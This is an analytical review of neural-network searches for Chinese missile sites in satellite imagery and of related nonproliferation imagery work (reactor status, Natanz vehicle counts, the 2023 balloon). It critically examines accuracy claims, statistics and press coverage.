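Six people then reviewed the candidates. The four novices were three undergraduates and a recent graduate on the university's IT staff. The two experts each had at least 1,000 hours of experience with such images. One was a student who had analyzed images in the military. The other was Davis, who had written the briefing after studying O'Connor's compilation. He may have recognized some of the sites, so his score is less informative than the others.

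| Searcher | Found, of 16 | Missed | False alarms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1, by eye | 15 | 1 | 0 | 76.8 hours |
| Student 2, by eye | 12 | 4 | 2 | 61.5 hours |
| Student 3, by eye | 14 | 2 | 0 | 41.5 hours |
| Novice 1, with detector | 15 | 1 | 1 | 34.9 minutes |
| Novice 2, with detector | 15 | 1 | 1 | 49.5 minutes |
| Novice 3, with detector | 11 | 5 | 1 | 45.0 minutes |
| Novice 4, with detector | 14 | 2 | 0 | 39.9 minutes |
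| Davis, with detector | 15 | 1 | 0 | 26.5 minutes |
| Veteran, with detector | 15 | 1 | 0 | 59.4 minutes |

These numbers come from the paper's tables, which contradict its text. According to the text, each student had zero to two misses and one or two false alarms. The team's percentages match the tables, so the mistake is probably in the text.

The average F1 score was 90.0% for the students and 89.9% for the novices. The averages are this close partly by luck, since one site more or less changes a person's recall by about 6 points, and the novices' scores ranged from 79% to 94%. With three people in one group and four in the other, the results can show that the novices were not drastically worse, but not that the two methods are equally accurate.

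Everyone who used the detector missed the site that the clustering program had discarded, because it never appeared on their screens. Apart from that, the four novices wrongly rejected real sites only five times in 60 chances, and one of them made four of those errors. The detector seems to have helped most in the box around Guangzhou. The students had missed sites there in 5 of 12 chances, but all six people with the detector found all four sites.

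### What the 42 minutes leaves out

The 42 minutes is the average time the four novices spent looking at candidates, and it excludes computer time. Scoring the chips took about 13 hours on four graphics processors in parallel. Before that, cutting up the images and loading them into a database took eight hours, apparently for each of the ten boxes. Preparing the training data and training the network took another 23 hours. Marcum and colleagues do not say how long it took to download the 66,000 image tiles or for people to check O'Connor's locations one by one.

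The figure of 81 times faster compares only human hours. The students averaged 59.9 hours, but they had also searched the land that the detector skipped, so the team subtracted an estimated 2.7 hours and divided the remaining 57.2 hours by 42.3 minutes. Including the 13 hours of scoring, the search with the detector took nearly 14 hours, which is only about four times faster. Preparing the ten boxes one after another on a single computer could take 80 hours, longer than students took on average to search the whole region by eye.

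More computers would shorten that time, just as more students would shorten the search by eye. For an agency or institute short of analysts, human hours are still the right measure, because the computer can run overnight. But the saving is largest for a group that already has a trained detector and uses it repeatedly. A small research center that wanted to search one region once would have to do all the preparation first, and the study doesn't show whether it would save any labor.

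Some of the speed may also have come from how the images were displayed. The students had to pan around in mapping software and record their finds, while the novices looked at one picture after another and pressed a key. At the novices' pace of 1.2 seconds per picture, a person could view all 66,000 tiles in about 22 hours without any detector. The search would probably take longer, since finding a site somewhere in a tile is harder than judging a spot that is already marked. But the team didn't test people using the same display without the detector, so it can't say how much of the gain came from the neural network.

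### The two new sites

All three students marked the same two places that were not on O'Connor's list. One was in a box where the list had no sites. Marcum and colleagues write that they evaluated every such mark and accepted it if they could positively identify a SAM site. They don't say who decided or whether that person looked at anything besides the satellite image. Later, five of the six people using the detector also accepted both places, while the sixth, Novice 3, accepted only one.

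This agreement makes a careless mistake unlikely, but everyone involved had learned what a SAM site looks like from the same material. Decoys or training grounds with the same layout, for example, could have fooled all of the reviewers. The team cites no documents, news reports or outside experts to confirm that the two places were SAM sites. It published the locations, and the university opened a demonstration website where readers could search the same images, so others could at least check the identification.

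One of the new sites is also the best evidence that the detector had learned something general. The detector flagged it even though its launch pads form a semicircle facing Taiwan, a layout found at none of the more than 100 other Chinese sites in the team's collection. Marcum and colleagues thought it was very likely a long-range system meant to defend the airspace over the Taiwan Strait. They inferred this from the direction the site faces, which is suggestive but doesn't establish the type of missile.

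### How many sites were really there

The two discoveries show how gaps in a reference list can distort measured performance. Against O'Connor's 14 sites alone, Student 1 would have found 13 and raised two false alarms, for a precision of 87%. With the two new sites added to the list, the same marks gave a precision of 100%. The sites may have been missing because the list was out of date, not because it was compiled carelessly. Marcum and colleagues cite the blog as it stood in August 2015, and Cannaday and colleagues later called the two sites "newer".

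Adding them to the list fixed only the errors that someone had noticed. A site that nobody found would not count as a miss, so every recall in the table could be too high. Marcum and colleagues were "extremely confident" that the total was 16, because so many people had searched without finding a seventeenth.

Their confidence has some basis for the search by eye. The three students missed 1, 4 and 2 of the 16 sites. If their errors were independent, the chance of all three missing the same site would be 1/16 × 4/16 × 2/16, or about one in 500. But the errors were clearly not independent, since most were in the same box. A site that is hard for one person to see, because of clutter or camouflage, is usually hard for others too. The six people who used the detector add little to this argument, because they could choose only from its candidates.

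The detector also learned from sites that O'Connor had recognized by eye. If he regularly overlooked some kind of site, it would be missing from both the training examples and the reference list, so the detector's score would not fall for failing to find it. The Missouri center later took up this problem in *Anthropogenic Object Localization* (2023), by Hurt, Popescu and colleagues, including Davis and Scott. They called measuring performance one of the greatest challenges in moving such detectors out of the laboratory, and wrote that establishing what is really on the ground over tens of thousands of square kilometers is intractable.

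### What this detector could not find

The detector's high scores apply only to sites small enough to fit its window. The worldwide version of ResNet-101 found about 94% of the sites in testing. If it had missed all 361 large sites that the team removed, its recall over the full 2,570 would have been about 81%. This is the worst case, because the detector might have recognized some of them from the part inside the window.

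The team doesn't report whether any of the 361 were in the Chinese search region. There may have been none, since the students could mark sites of any size, and Students 1 and 3 marked only the 16 known sites. But in a country with many large sites, this detector could miss a whole class of air defenses, and the user couldn't tell from its output.

The search also could not show how many missile units China had on that coast. The team had combined the active and inactive sites from O'Connor's list, since one image often can't distinguish them. The reviewers could zoom in to look for missiles or launch vehicles, but they recorded only whether they accepted a candidate as a site. Sixteen accepted sites could therefore mean 16 missile batteries or a smaller number that moved among them. Finding out which would require repeated images of each site, and the study used one set of images.

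Davis warned against applying the result to missiles that move. In an interview with SpaceNews, he called North Korea's mobile launchers "a harder problem" because they can hide in a cave, come out and launch a test missile. Sharper images would not solve this, because a launcher may be gone within hours, whereas a SAM site stays in place for years and can be found even in images that are months old. Davis also told Fox News that all machine learning produces false positives and that his team's work had so far been used only in research.

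### The press accounts

The computer took about 13 hours to search the area, and the analysts who worked with its help took 42 minutes. Most of the news stories credited the computer with the analysts' work. This began with the university's own release, which correctly says that the network assisted human analysts but gives 42 minutes as the search time of "the deep learning approach". SpaceNews went further and reported that the computer had searched the area in less than an hour.

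SpaceNews also wrote that the software had matched the 90% accuracy of human analysts. The 90% was the novices' F1 score after they had discarded the software's false alarms. Without that review, the software's 2,079 candidates would have had an F1 score of about 1.4%. Fox News reported that the software, when paired with people, produced fewer false positives than human analysts alone. The four novices made three false alarms in total and the three students made two, so their rates were about the same, and only the two experts did better.

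The International Business Times made the largest errors. It reported that the program could identify 90 confirmed SAM sites in 45 minutes, although there were only 16 in the region. The reporter may have taken the number from the 94 training sites or the 90% score. The story also gave the search area as 55,923 square miles instead of about 34,200. Somebody had apparently multiplied the rounded figure of 90,000 square km by 0.621, which converts kilometers to miles but not square kilometers to square miles. The story cited Popular Mechanics and Wired as sources and suggested using the program to find camouflaged sites, which the Missouri team had not tested.

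## The 2020 study on reducing false alarms

In the 2017 search, each reviewer had to sort through more than 2,000 false candidates to find 15 real sites. Davis and Scott then searched the same stretch of coast again with Alan Cannaday and two other Missouri colleagues, trying to remove most of the false candidates before anyone looked at them. Most look-alikes lack a SAM site's launch pads, missiles, and transporter-erector-launchers (TELs), the vehicles that carry, raise and fire the missiles. The team trained separate detectors for these parts and used them to check each candidate.

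### The first scan

The new site detector was a NASNet, a type of network whose layout came from an automated search instead of a human designer. The team trained it on 101 Chinese sites outside the search region, seven more than in 2017, and again took four negative examples 5 km from each site. The image chips were 299 m wide, a little larger than before.

In fivefold cross-validation, NASNet recognized 99.0% of the sites and 99.8% of the negatives, missing about one site and raising about one false alarm. Its average accuracy was 99.4%, about 1.2 points higher than the 98.2% that the 2017 network, ResNet-101, had scored on Chinese sites. The paper overstates the gap by comparing NASNet with ResNet-101's score on sites worldwide, which was 96.4%.

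The search was a better test. The detector scanned about 66,000 image tiles, and the team kept every chip that scored at least 90%, a looser cutoff than the 99% used in 2017. The team reported that 2,079 chips passed, about 44 times fewer than with ResNet-101. That ratio relies on a doubtful count of 93,000 hits for the earlier search. With the 9,278 hits that Marcum and colleagues listed, it would be about 4.5. The 2,079 figure is also suspicious because it exactly matches the number of candidates left after clustering in the 2017 search, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

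A clustering program then merged neighboring hits into candidates. For each hit, it added up the scores of the hits around it, multiplying each by a weight that depends on distance:

weight = exp(−d/R) if d is less than R, and 0 otherwise

Here d is the distance between the two hits and R is 300 m. A hit at the same spot counts in full, one 100 m away counts for 72%, and one just inside 300 m counts for 37%. Hits farther away don't count. A tight cluster of hits therefore scores much higher than the same number spread over a wide area.

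This left 354 candidates. All 16 known sites were among them, including the one that the clustering program had discarded in 2017.

### Checking for the parts

For each candidate, the team cut a new image 640 m across at 0.5 m per pixel and ran the component detectors over it. The 354 images cover about 145 square km, less than 0.2% of the region, so the finer scan added relatively little work.

The team had labelled 3,910 empty launch pads, 1,976 missiles, 2,733 TELs and 1,179 groups of two or more TELs, all at Chinese sites outside the region. They trained one detector for each of these four classes and a fifth for launch pads, whether empty or occupied. The chips were 64 m wide for pads and TEL groups and 32 m wide for missiles and single TELs.

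All five detectors had F1 scores above 99% in testing, but these scores may be too high. There are about 97 labels per site, but a site usually has only four to six pads, so the team probably used images of each site from several dates. In that case, the same pad could have appeared in both the training and test groups. The paper doesn't mention any step to prevent this.

The program clustered these hits too, with a radius of 32 m, about half the usual distance between launch pads in China. It kept only chips that scored at least 99%.

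The cluster scores were not yet comparable. A detector that moves in smaller steps produces more hits on the same object, and each hit also has more neighbors to add to its score. Cannaday and colleagues therefore divided each score by the approximate maximum that a cluster could reach:

maximum score = π² × (R/step)⁴ × (2 − 4/e)

About π × (R/step)² chips fit within the radius. Each chip can receive at most 2 − 4/e (about 0.53) times that number from its neighbors, because distant neighbors count less. Multiplying the number of chips by this maximum per chip gives the formula. Halving the step raises the overall maximum sixteenfold even though nothing on the ground has changed, and the division cancels this effect.

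The team also stopped counting hits more than R from a cluster's center, because such hits had often turned out to be false. They tried subtracting points for distant hits too, but this didn't improve the F1 scores further.

### From parts to a decision

The team tried four measures of the evidence for each part: the highest score of any chip, the number of hits, the number of clusters, and the sum of the normalized cluster scores. All four covered only the area within 150 m of the candidate's center.

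They then set a threshold for each measurement, using images of known sites outside the region and nearby images without a site, and chose the value that gave the best F1 score. For TELs, for example, the best threshold was three clusters. A lower threshold would have let through more false alarms, and a higher one would have rejected more real sites.

The simplest way to combine the parts was to accept a candidate if any part passed its threshold. The team also trained a small neural network, with two layers of 100 units, to decide using all the measurements together. A third method combined five if-then rules based on expert knowledge with weights learned from the data.

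The practice images were probably too easy. Their negatives were pieces of land near a SAM site, whereas the site detector had already wrongly flagged every false candidate in the search region. Real sites were also probably rarer among the candidates than among the practice images. One candidate in 22 was a real site, compared with one practice image in five if each practice site had four negatives, as in the original training set. A threshold that gives the best F1 score on such a mix will usually be too lenient when real sites are rarer.

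### How many false alarms were left

| Stage | Candidates | Real sites kept | Precision | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 detector | about 2,100 | 16 | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| NASNet site detector | 354 | 16 | 4.5% | 8.6% |
| With parts, keeping all 16 sites | 55 | 16 | 29.1% | 45.1% |
| With parts, best F1 score | 26 | 15 | 57.7% | 71.4% |

The first row follows the 2020 paper, which reports that the 2017 detector found all 16 sites. But the reviewers in 2017 saw 15 sites among 2,079 candidates, a precision of 0.7%.

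Changing the site detector reduced the list of candidate sites by a factor of six before the team looked for any parts. Searching for parts then reduced it by another factor of six without losing a site. False alarms fell from 338 to 39, or 88%. The five best combinations that kept every site each cut false alarms by at least 85%.

The paper also reports a 96.75% reduction in errors, but the combination that achieved it missed three of the 16 sites. It ranks highest because the team counted a false alarm and a missed site as one error each. For most searches, a missed site is worse, because the novices in 2017 needed only about 1.2 seconds to look at a candidate, while nobody may ever look again at a site the program has rejected. Cannaday and colleagues acknowledge that it is often better to accept more false alarms when the object is very rare.

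Much of the improvement in F1 score came from detecting launch pads alone. Using only the detector for empty and occupied pads, with a simple threshold, the team kept 13 real sites and nine false alarms, for an F1 score of 68%. The best combination of all five detectors kept 15 real sites and 11 false alarms, for 71%. With so few sites, this difference is too small to show that the more complex method is better. The other detectors seem to have mattered more for keeping all 16 sites, since the five best results that did so all combined several detectors.

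At the novices' pace, a person would need about 42 minutes to review the 2017 list, seven minutes for the 354 candidates and one minute for the 55. Checking for parts therefore saves about six minutes of human work in this region, but it requires training five more detectors. The saving would be larger across a whole country. At the same rates, an area the size of China would produce about 220,000 false alarms with the 2017 detector, which would take roughly 75 hours to review. NASNet would produce about 37,000, which would take roughly 12 hours, and the check for parts would reduce these to about 4,200, or roughly an hour and a half of review. But deserts and mountains might produce false alarms at quite different rates from the southeast coast.

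### Ranking the candidates instead

The team also tried keeping all 354 candidates and ranking the most likely ones first. They added the scores of the parts to the score of the site itself, giving launch pads a weight of 4, TEL groups 2, and everything else 1. The average position of the 16 real sites improved from 62.8 to 15.9. A perfect ranking would have an average of 8.5.

Ranking is safer than discarding, since a reviewer with more time can read further down the list. But one site could be ranked far below the others without this being clear from the average. The average would be the same if 15 sites had taken the top 15 places and the last had been around 134th. A reviewer who wanted to find every site would need to know the position of the last one, which the paper doesn't give.

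The missile detector's original negatives came from land outside the sites, so it could do well in training by recognizing the launch pad under the missile. The team trained another version with the other parts, including empty pads, among the negatives. When they added that version's scores to the site scores in the ranking tests, the average position of the real sites worsened to 79.1, compared with 43.6 for the original version. Cannaday and colleagues think training the detector to ignore the pad made the examples ambiguous. If so, the original missile detector was partly detecting launch pads, and its agreement with the launch-pad detector was weaker evidence than it seemed.

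### What 16 out of 16 proves

A detector could find all 16 sites and still have a fairly high miss rate. If it finds each site independently with probability p, it finds all 16 with probability p¹⁶. A detector that misses one site in ten on average would therefore get a perfect score 18.5% of the time.

The exact two-sided 95% lower bound on recall is the value of p at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

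p = 0.025^(1/16) = 0.794

The result therefore doesn't rule out a true recall as low as about 79%. The combination with the best F1 score found 15 of the 16 sites, which puts the lower bound on its recall at about 70%. To raise the lower bound to 95%, the team would have needed to find all of 72 sites.

Even 79% is too favorable an estimate for the list of 55. The team tried more than 200 combinations of parts, measurements and methods, scored them all on the same 16 sites, and reported the best. They had trained the detectors and set the thresholds elsewhere, but they picked the combination after seeing which ones kept every site, so some of its success may be luck. A fairer test would be to choose one combination in advance and run it on a new region.

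The bound also applies only to sites like the 16 on the reference list. A real site missing from the list would count as a false alarm if the detector flagged it. The paper describes no human review of the 338 candidates that the team scored as false, so it is unclear whether any of them were real.

All the sites used for training and testing were in China, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work elsewhere. The 32 m clustering radius was chosen to suit the spacing of Chinese launch pads, and other countries may use different vehicles and layouts.

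The team didn't report separate results for occupied and empty sites, but it did train a detector on bare pads to account for empty ones. The five best combinations that kept every site all used this detector. The study did not test camouflage, which would be harder to handle because nets over the launchers or soil over the pads would hide the parts that the second scan looks for.

### Missile-site detectors since 2020

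Later projects have mostly made detectors easier to train or more useful to analysts. They offer less evidence that false alarms have become rarer, because the published academic tests used small sets of selected images instead of whole regions.

Yadav, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *An Optimal RetinaNet Model For Automatic Satellite Image-Based Missile Site Detection*, tried to find out how few training images they needed. Most of the team worked at the Indian Institute of Technology Roorkee, and one member at an Indian defense laboratory. They used RetinaNet, which finds an object and draws a box around it in one pass, and trained it on images of only 30 sites. On ten test images, one version found seven sites with four false alarms, and another found eight with 17 false alarms. They claim their method is nearly eight times as fast as the 2017 search, but they compare their computer time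 with the time people spent reviewing candidates in that search. They also say that a fully trained model would need no manual verification, which is hard to justify when the version with fewer false alarms missed three sites in ten.

Language models that can also process images offer a different advantage, because they can explain what an image shows. In *MilChat*, Köksal and Alatan (2025) adapted a small one to describe SAM sites. They started from a public list of sites, had an expert in military images check the pictures, and kept 318 images of 129 sites. They trained the model to reason from features such as launch pads and radars before reaching a conclusion, then rewarded it for using words such as "missile" about military images and avoiding them about civilian ones. It reached over 80% recall and 98% precision. This was an improvement on hard cases, because a much larger general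 model had described most of the military images in the test without mentioning anything military.

Two thirds of the test images were military, and the results imply about three false alarms per 100 civilian images. In a search where only one image in a thousand showed a SAM site, about one in 40 flagged images would actually show one. The civilian images also came from in and around cities, so the model may have learned partly to tell remote places from populated ones. The Missouri team's negative images, taken 5 km from each site, guarded against this better.

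Companies have concentrated on watching sites and launchers. Scale AI's *SAM Introduction* describes a system, developed with US Air Force funding, that first finds the site and then looks inside it for radars, launchers, missiles and other vehicles. This keeps it from flagging trucks in a nearby parking lot. The system also receives a map of what an analyst marked in an earlier image, which Scale AI reports improved detection of all four kinds of object. The map helps detect a radar's arrival at a known site, but it isn't available in a search for unknown sites.

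Moving launchers remain harder to assess. Demarest's *South Korea company fuses AI with imagery to detect ballistic missiles* reports that in May 2023 the South Korean company SI Analytics presented a project that combines images from several satellite operators to look for North Korean missile activity, with experts checking the findings. Preligens' *Spotting Russian SAM systems with AI* advertises a detector for Russian S-300 and S-400 launchers, with an example near Engels Air Base. One successful example doesn't show how many launchers the software misses. The doctoral thesis *Information fusion for robust detection of scarce features/objects* continued the academic work at Missouri by combining several detectors to draw more accurate boxes around transporter erector launchers.

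Researchers working on other subjects have also reduced the need for labels, which took years to collect for SAM sites. *Bootstrapping Rare Object Detection in High-Resolution Satellite Imagery* (2024) describes a way to choose which image patches a person should label first, so that rare objects turn up more often than they would at random. The method was tested on cattle enclosures in images covering about 4,300 square km of Kenya and Tanzania. *Lens* (2026) lets an analyst click on an object to search for similar ones without training a new detector. This could help a small group that has only one or two examples of a new type of missile site, but neither method has been tested on that problem.

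## Neural networks in nonproliferation groups' work, 2018–2023

Engineers and software companies, not nonproliferation specialists, built most of the missile-site detectors. The Middlebury center does not appear to have published a neural-network detector of missile or air-defense sites, and the published search for air-defense sites came from the University of Missouri. When nonproliferation researchers used neural networks or other machine learning, they usually did so for narrower jobs, such as mapping new roads, counting vehicles or judging whether a reactor was running.

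Some of the groups' work was on documents instead of images. In *Machine Learning Applications in Nonproliferation*, a study for the Middlebury center, Withorne (2020) examined how algorithms could strengthen controls on trade in sensitive goods. In *Automated Processing of Open Source Information for Nonproliferation Purposes*, Stewart, Lee and ElGebaly (2018) of King's College London tried software that matched names in a text to entries in a database made from Wikipedia. They judged only eight of the 14 matches they list correct. In one error, the software mistook an Iranian missile called the Saeqeh for a fighter jet with the same name. They thought machine learning would be useful in their field but that its exact uses were still "poorly defined".

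### Mountain roads in North Korea

The Middlebury center came closest to a machine-learning search in a joint project with Planet and OmniSci, a company that sold software for exploring very large databases. According to an undated talk summary by OmniSci, the center's analysts had noticed that North Korea often hid possible missile production sites at the ends of new mountain roads. They wanted to use this pattern to find more sites.

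The machine learning came from Planet, which supplied a monthly map of new and altered roads at 5 m resolution. The center combined this map with each location's elevation, slope and position in the terrain. It knew of fewer than 20 sites, so its analysts worked out, partly by hand, what those sites had in common and searched the whole country for similar places instead of training a detector. Planet wrote in *Finding purposefully hidden sites with GPUs and ML* that they found "hundreds of potential new sites", which the center planned to explore and monitor.

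OmniSci does not report how many of these places were missile sites, or whether the search also picked out the known ones. Most were probably false alarms, since new mountain roads also lead to mines, dams and logging camps. If there were 300 candidates and North Korea had 20 undiscovered sites, for example, at most 7% of the candidates could be real. If the analysts had originally found the known sites by following new roads, the pattern would partly reflect how they searched, and a site on an old road would be as hard to find as before.

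Steven De La Fuente, a student at the Middlebury Institute, worked on the related problem of separating buildings from countryside. He combined Planet's near-infrared images of Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex, with radar images from the European Sentinel-1 satellites. Plants reflect near-infrared light strongly and buildings return radar pulses distinctively, so the two are easier to tell apart in the combined images. *Nuclear surveillance from space* (Lopatka, 2022) reports that machine learning seems to separate built-up from rural land better with such data than older algorithms did with ordinary images. The article gives no error rates, and Yongbyon is a large site that analysts have known about for decades.

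### Judging whether a reactor is running

Zoe Gastelum and Timothy Shead of Sandia National Laboratories, a government laboratory that a private contractor runs for the US Department of Energy, published a more thorough test. The department's nuclear security agency paid for the study. Gastelum and Shead wanted to help the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants around the world, sort through the huge number of photographs that people post online. In *Inferring the Operational Status of Nuclear Facilities with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), they tested whether a network could tell from a photograph taken on the ground if a plant was operating.

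Gastelum and Shead judged whether a plant was running by the steam that usually rises from its wide, curved cooling towers when it is. They downloaded 4,460 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, using search terms such as "nuclear power plant", and labelled them by hand. Cooling towers appeared in 1,803 of the pictures and steam plumes in 1,193. The researchers did not count pictures taken inside a tower, because a photographer can stand there only if the plant has closed.

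Before training a network, they checked how reliably a visible plume of steam showed that a plant was running. They found 236 pictures of cooling towers that users had tagged with a location near one of 22 American nuclear power sites, then checked official records to see whether the plant was producing at least half its normal power that day. The plume was a good guide, though weather sometimes hid it. At one site, a coal plant with its own cooling towers stood next to the nuclear plant, so a photographer could easily have photographed the wrong towers.

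Their first network, trained from scratch, did poorly. They tried more than 10,000 versions, and the most common accuracy was 74%. They concluded that they had too few pictures and switched to VGG-16, a network already trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, as the Missouri team did with its detectors. They retrained only its later layers. One version gave separate answers for the tower and the plume, and another sorted each picture into one of four categories: tower, plume, both or neither. Both versions counted a plant as operating only if they recognized both a tower and a plume.

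| Who or what judged the 236 pictures | Precision for "operating" | Recall for "operating" | Precision for "not operating" | Recall for "not operating" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People looking for a plume | 96% | 95% | 89% | 91% |
| Network with two separate answers | 95% | 83% | 66% | 87% |
| Network with four categories | 94% | 87% | 71% | 86% |

The accuracy of over 90% claimed in the study's abstract is for recognizing towers and plumes in the full set of pictures, where the network with two answers scored 90.6% and the other 85.5%. Accuracy was lower for judging whether a plant was running. The figures in the table imply that plants were running in about 70% of the 236 pictures, which makes the two networks right about 84% and 87% of the time. Answering "operating" every time would have been right about 70% of the time.

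The networks were least reliable when they classed a plant as idle. About a third of those answers were wrong, partly because the networks classed a plant as idle if they missed either the tower or the plume. These errors matter to inspectors, who would be particularly worried about a plant that was running when its government said it was shut.

Gastelum and Shead trained the networks to detect towers and plumes but report no test of which parts of a picture the networks used. They also divided the pictures at random, so photographs of the same plant could appear in both the training and test sets and inflate the scores.

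The method could help the IAEA monitor plants that governments have declared, but it would not find secret ones, because Flickr users photograph places they know about and can get close to. Of the 236 pictures, 27% came from sites that had closed or never opened. Many reactors also have no cooling tower of this shape.

Heat can be a better clue for such reactors. Bermudez, Cha and colleagues (2022), who study North Korea at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, used thermal images from the Landsat satellites to examine a small reactor at Yongbyon. They concluded that the reactor was running because the images showed it discharging warm water in January and February 2022.

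In the summer of 2023 the British company Satellite Vu launched HotSat-1, which Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) called the first commercial satellite to take sharp thermal images. Stanford researchers and students compared its images with ordinary ones and with other public information, and judged that a previously dormant North Korean reactor was "likely operational", according to HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024).

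That seminar summary doesn't name the reactor or give temperatures, so readers can't compare the result with other evidence. It also credits the judgment to analysts and students, and presents AI as the longer-term goal. Stanford HAI wrote that there was still no automatic way to tell whether a site was making nuclear weapons, because the visible signs are subtle, vary from plant to plant and are often deliberately hidden.

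### Counting vehicles at Natanz

In 2021 two other Stanford students, Arelena Shala and Katharine Leede, used a commercial detector to follow construction near Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment complex. They did the work for an arms control course taught by Rose Gottemoeller, a former senior American official. The image analyst Allison Puccioni suggested the site and introduced them to BlackSky, whose satellites can photograph the same place several times a day, according to CISAC's *A class project shines new light on an Iranian nuclear facility*.

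Orbital Insight, which sold automated image analysis, ran its object-detection algorithm on 84 satellite images taken between May 2018 and May 2021, or about one every 13 days. The algorithm counted vehicles in the parking lot outside the main complex and in a support area for the new construction to the south. Shala and Leede concluded that construction had begun between 30 August and 14 September 2020 and that the number of vehicles at the site had grown ninefold over the next three months. They also saw new roads and growing mounds of excavated earth.

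BlackSky also took pictures in quick succession as a satellite passed over, and the students joined these into short animations. One showed vehicles moving back and forth over a short distance outside a tunnel. The students thought the vehicles were probably levelling the road so that workers could move something heavy inside.

Shala and Leede concluded with high confidence that Iran was building an underground facility to assemble advanced centrifuges. The vehicle counts are good evidence of when the work began and how quickly it grew, but not of its purpose, because digging an underground warehouse would bring similar trucks. CISAC doesn't explain what evidence established the purpose, and it doesn't give the algorithm's error rate or the vehicle counts. Without the counts, a ninefold increase could mean a rise from two vehicles to 18 or from 20 to 180.

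The students had help from Gottemoeller, Puccioni and experts at both companies. They presented their findings to the class and published them in *Jane's Intelligence Review* in July 2021. CISAC mentions no formal outside review, though the magazine's editors presumably examined the article. The *New York Times*'s visual investigations team also covered the work, but CISAC doesn't say whether the *Times* reporters checked the counts.

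### The balloon and its launch site

On 4 February 2023, an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon about 60 m tall off South Carolina. China said it was a weather balloon that had blown off course, while the American government said it was part of a surveillance program. Researchers at the Middlebury center looked for its launch site. Separately, Synthetaic, an AI company, searched for the balloon itself in satellite images.

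The Middlebury search began with a tip to the *Wall Street Journal* that the launch site was in northeastern China or Inner Mongolia. Sam Lair, a master's student, and a colleague searched Planet's images of the region and found a launch site, Monterey County Now reported. Then the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence believed the balloon had come from Hainan, an island off China's southern coast, and the team started looking there.

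They found a likely site partly because it resembled one they had found in Dorbod Banner, Inner Mongolia. Both had a large concrete pad, a small radar on top of a support building, and another tall building that might be a hangar. The pad on Hainan was round and about 140 m across, while the one in Dorbod Banner had straight sides. In *No cameras allowed near balloon launching pad in China's Hainan island*, Michael Duitsman, one of the researchers, told NBC News that the site had handled balloons since at least 2016. An older picture on Google Earth showed a balloon being prepared there.

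That picture is strong evidence of what the site was for, but the researchers told NBC News that they couldn't confirm this particular balloon had flown from there. NBC's reporters visited and found a sign describing the place as a military zone, but local people blocked their cameras with umbrellas. An American official and a former senior military official told NBC that the balloon had come from Hainan but didn't identify a site.

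The Middlebury Institute credited a team of students and staff for the discovery. None of these accounts mentions a neural network. The original tip had pointed to a region more than 2,000 km from Hainan, but the search there still helped because the team learned what a Chinese balloon base looks like.

Nobody had yet found the Chinese balloon in a satellite image, so Synthetaic's founder, Corey Jaskolski, drew his own example for training a detector. Many satellites photograph the ground through different color filters a fraction of a second apart, and software then lines up the ground in the separate pictures. A balloon high above the ground doesn't line up, so Jaskolski expected it to appear as a row of colored blobs. In Planet's *How we tracked the Chinese balloon in satellite data*, he compares his drawing to a red, green and blue snowman.

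Jaskolski gave the drawing to RAIC, the company's image-search tool, and used it to search images of South Carolina from before the balloon came down. RAIC returned a correct match within two minutes. The tool groups possible matches by similarity, and the user marks the correct ones to improve the next search. Once he had a real picture of the balloon, he used that instead of the drawing.

He then traced the balloon backward in time across the United States to a point north of Spokane, Washington. He used wind models and social media posts to estimate where it had been the day before, which kept each search fairly small. He lost it over Alaska, so the company searched seven days of images covering eastern China, Taiwan, the Koreas, much of Japan and the surrounding seas, about 60 terabytes. RAIC found the balloon near Taiwan, and tracing the winds back from there led to a point 25 km off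 Hainan on 15 January.

The *New York Times* worked with Synthetaic to check the matches by calculating the object's height. The method, which the newspaper explains in *Tracking the Chinese Balloon From Space* (2023), uses the distance between the balloon's apparent positions in two pictures taken moments apart. By similar triangles, the height is approximately:

height = H × p ÷ (b + p)

Here H is the satellite's height above the ground, b is how far it moved between the two pictures, and p is how far the balloon seemed to move across the ground. In an invented example, a satellite 500 km up moves 7.5 km and the balloon seems to move 280 m, so the balloon is about 18 km high. If wind had carried the balloon only 30 m along the satellite's path between the pictures, that height would be wrong by nearly 2 km.

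This calculation can rule out a colored roof or a boat, because neither is kilometers above the ground. Jaskolski also compared each object's size and shape with the balloon's and checked whether the winds could have taken it there. The *Times* consulted an outside expert on satellite images, Dr. Alemohammad, who explained why the method worked without the usual training examples. But the newspaper made its calculations with the company whose discovery it was checking, using satellite data from Planet, so the check wasn't fully independent.

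RAIC also found a second, similar balloon over Colombia. *Detection of Moving Objects in Earth Observation Satellite Images* (2024), by other researchers, uses Planet's images of both balloons to test a method for detecting moving objects.

Synthetaic counted 12 detections of the main balloon. The dates the *Times* lists cover 10 of the 21 days from 15 January to 4 February, with none from 22 to 30 January. These detections were enough to trace a route because each sighting narrowed the search for the next. Neither Synthetaic nor the *Times* reports how many false matches Jaskolski discarded.

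Jaskolski wrote that the company had tracked the balloon to its "original launch location", which is more than the images show. The earliest sighting was 116 km from a possible launch site on Hainan's east coast, probably the one the Middlebury team had found. A balloon moving at 10 m per second would cover that distance in a little over three hours. A company representative was more careful, telling Taiwan News that daily pictures couldn't show the journey in detail and that the company had traced the origin to near Hainan.

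RAIC also helped with a later investigation by the BBC program *Panorama*, according to Taiwan News. The journalists had social media reports of a balloon over Taiwan in September 2021, and Synthetaic searched images from that place and time using a picture of the balloon seen over the United States. The company also says that RAIC found more possible launch sites in mainland China and Mongolia from a single example, but it doesn't report whether anyone confirmed them. Of the company's searches, this one was most like the Missouri search because it had no sightings or wind data to narrow the area.

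### Watching a known site and finding a new one

Researchers had the clearest success with neural networks and similar tools when they already knew roughly where to look. A search for unknown sites requires far more correct decisions. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of the images it should ignore would produce about one false alarm on 84 images of Natanz, with one decision per image, and about 197,000 on the 19.7 million image chips in the 2017 Missouri search. Counting vehicles takes many decisions per image, but a person could still check all 84 images by eye.

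Some errors also matter less at a known site. If a detector misses 30% of vehicles in every image, a real increase from 10 to 90 still appears as a ninefold increase, from 7 to 63. The measured trend is wrong only if the error rate changes, for example because later images are sharper or the construction crew starts parking under a roof. In a search for unknown sites, a detector that misses 30% of the sites leaves them undiscovered.

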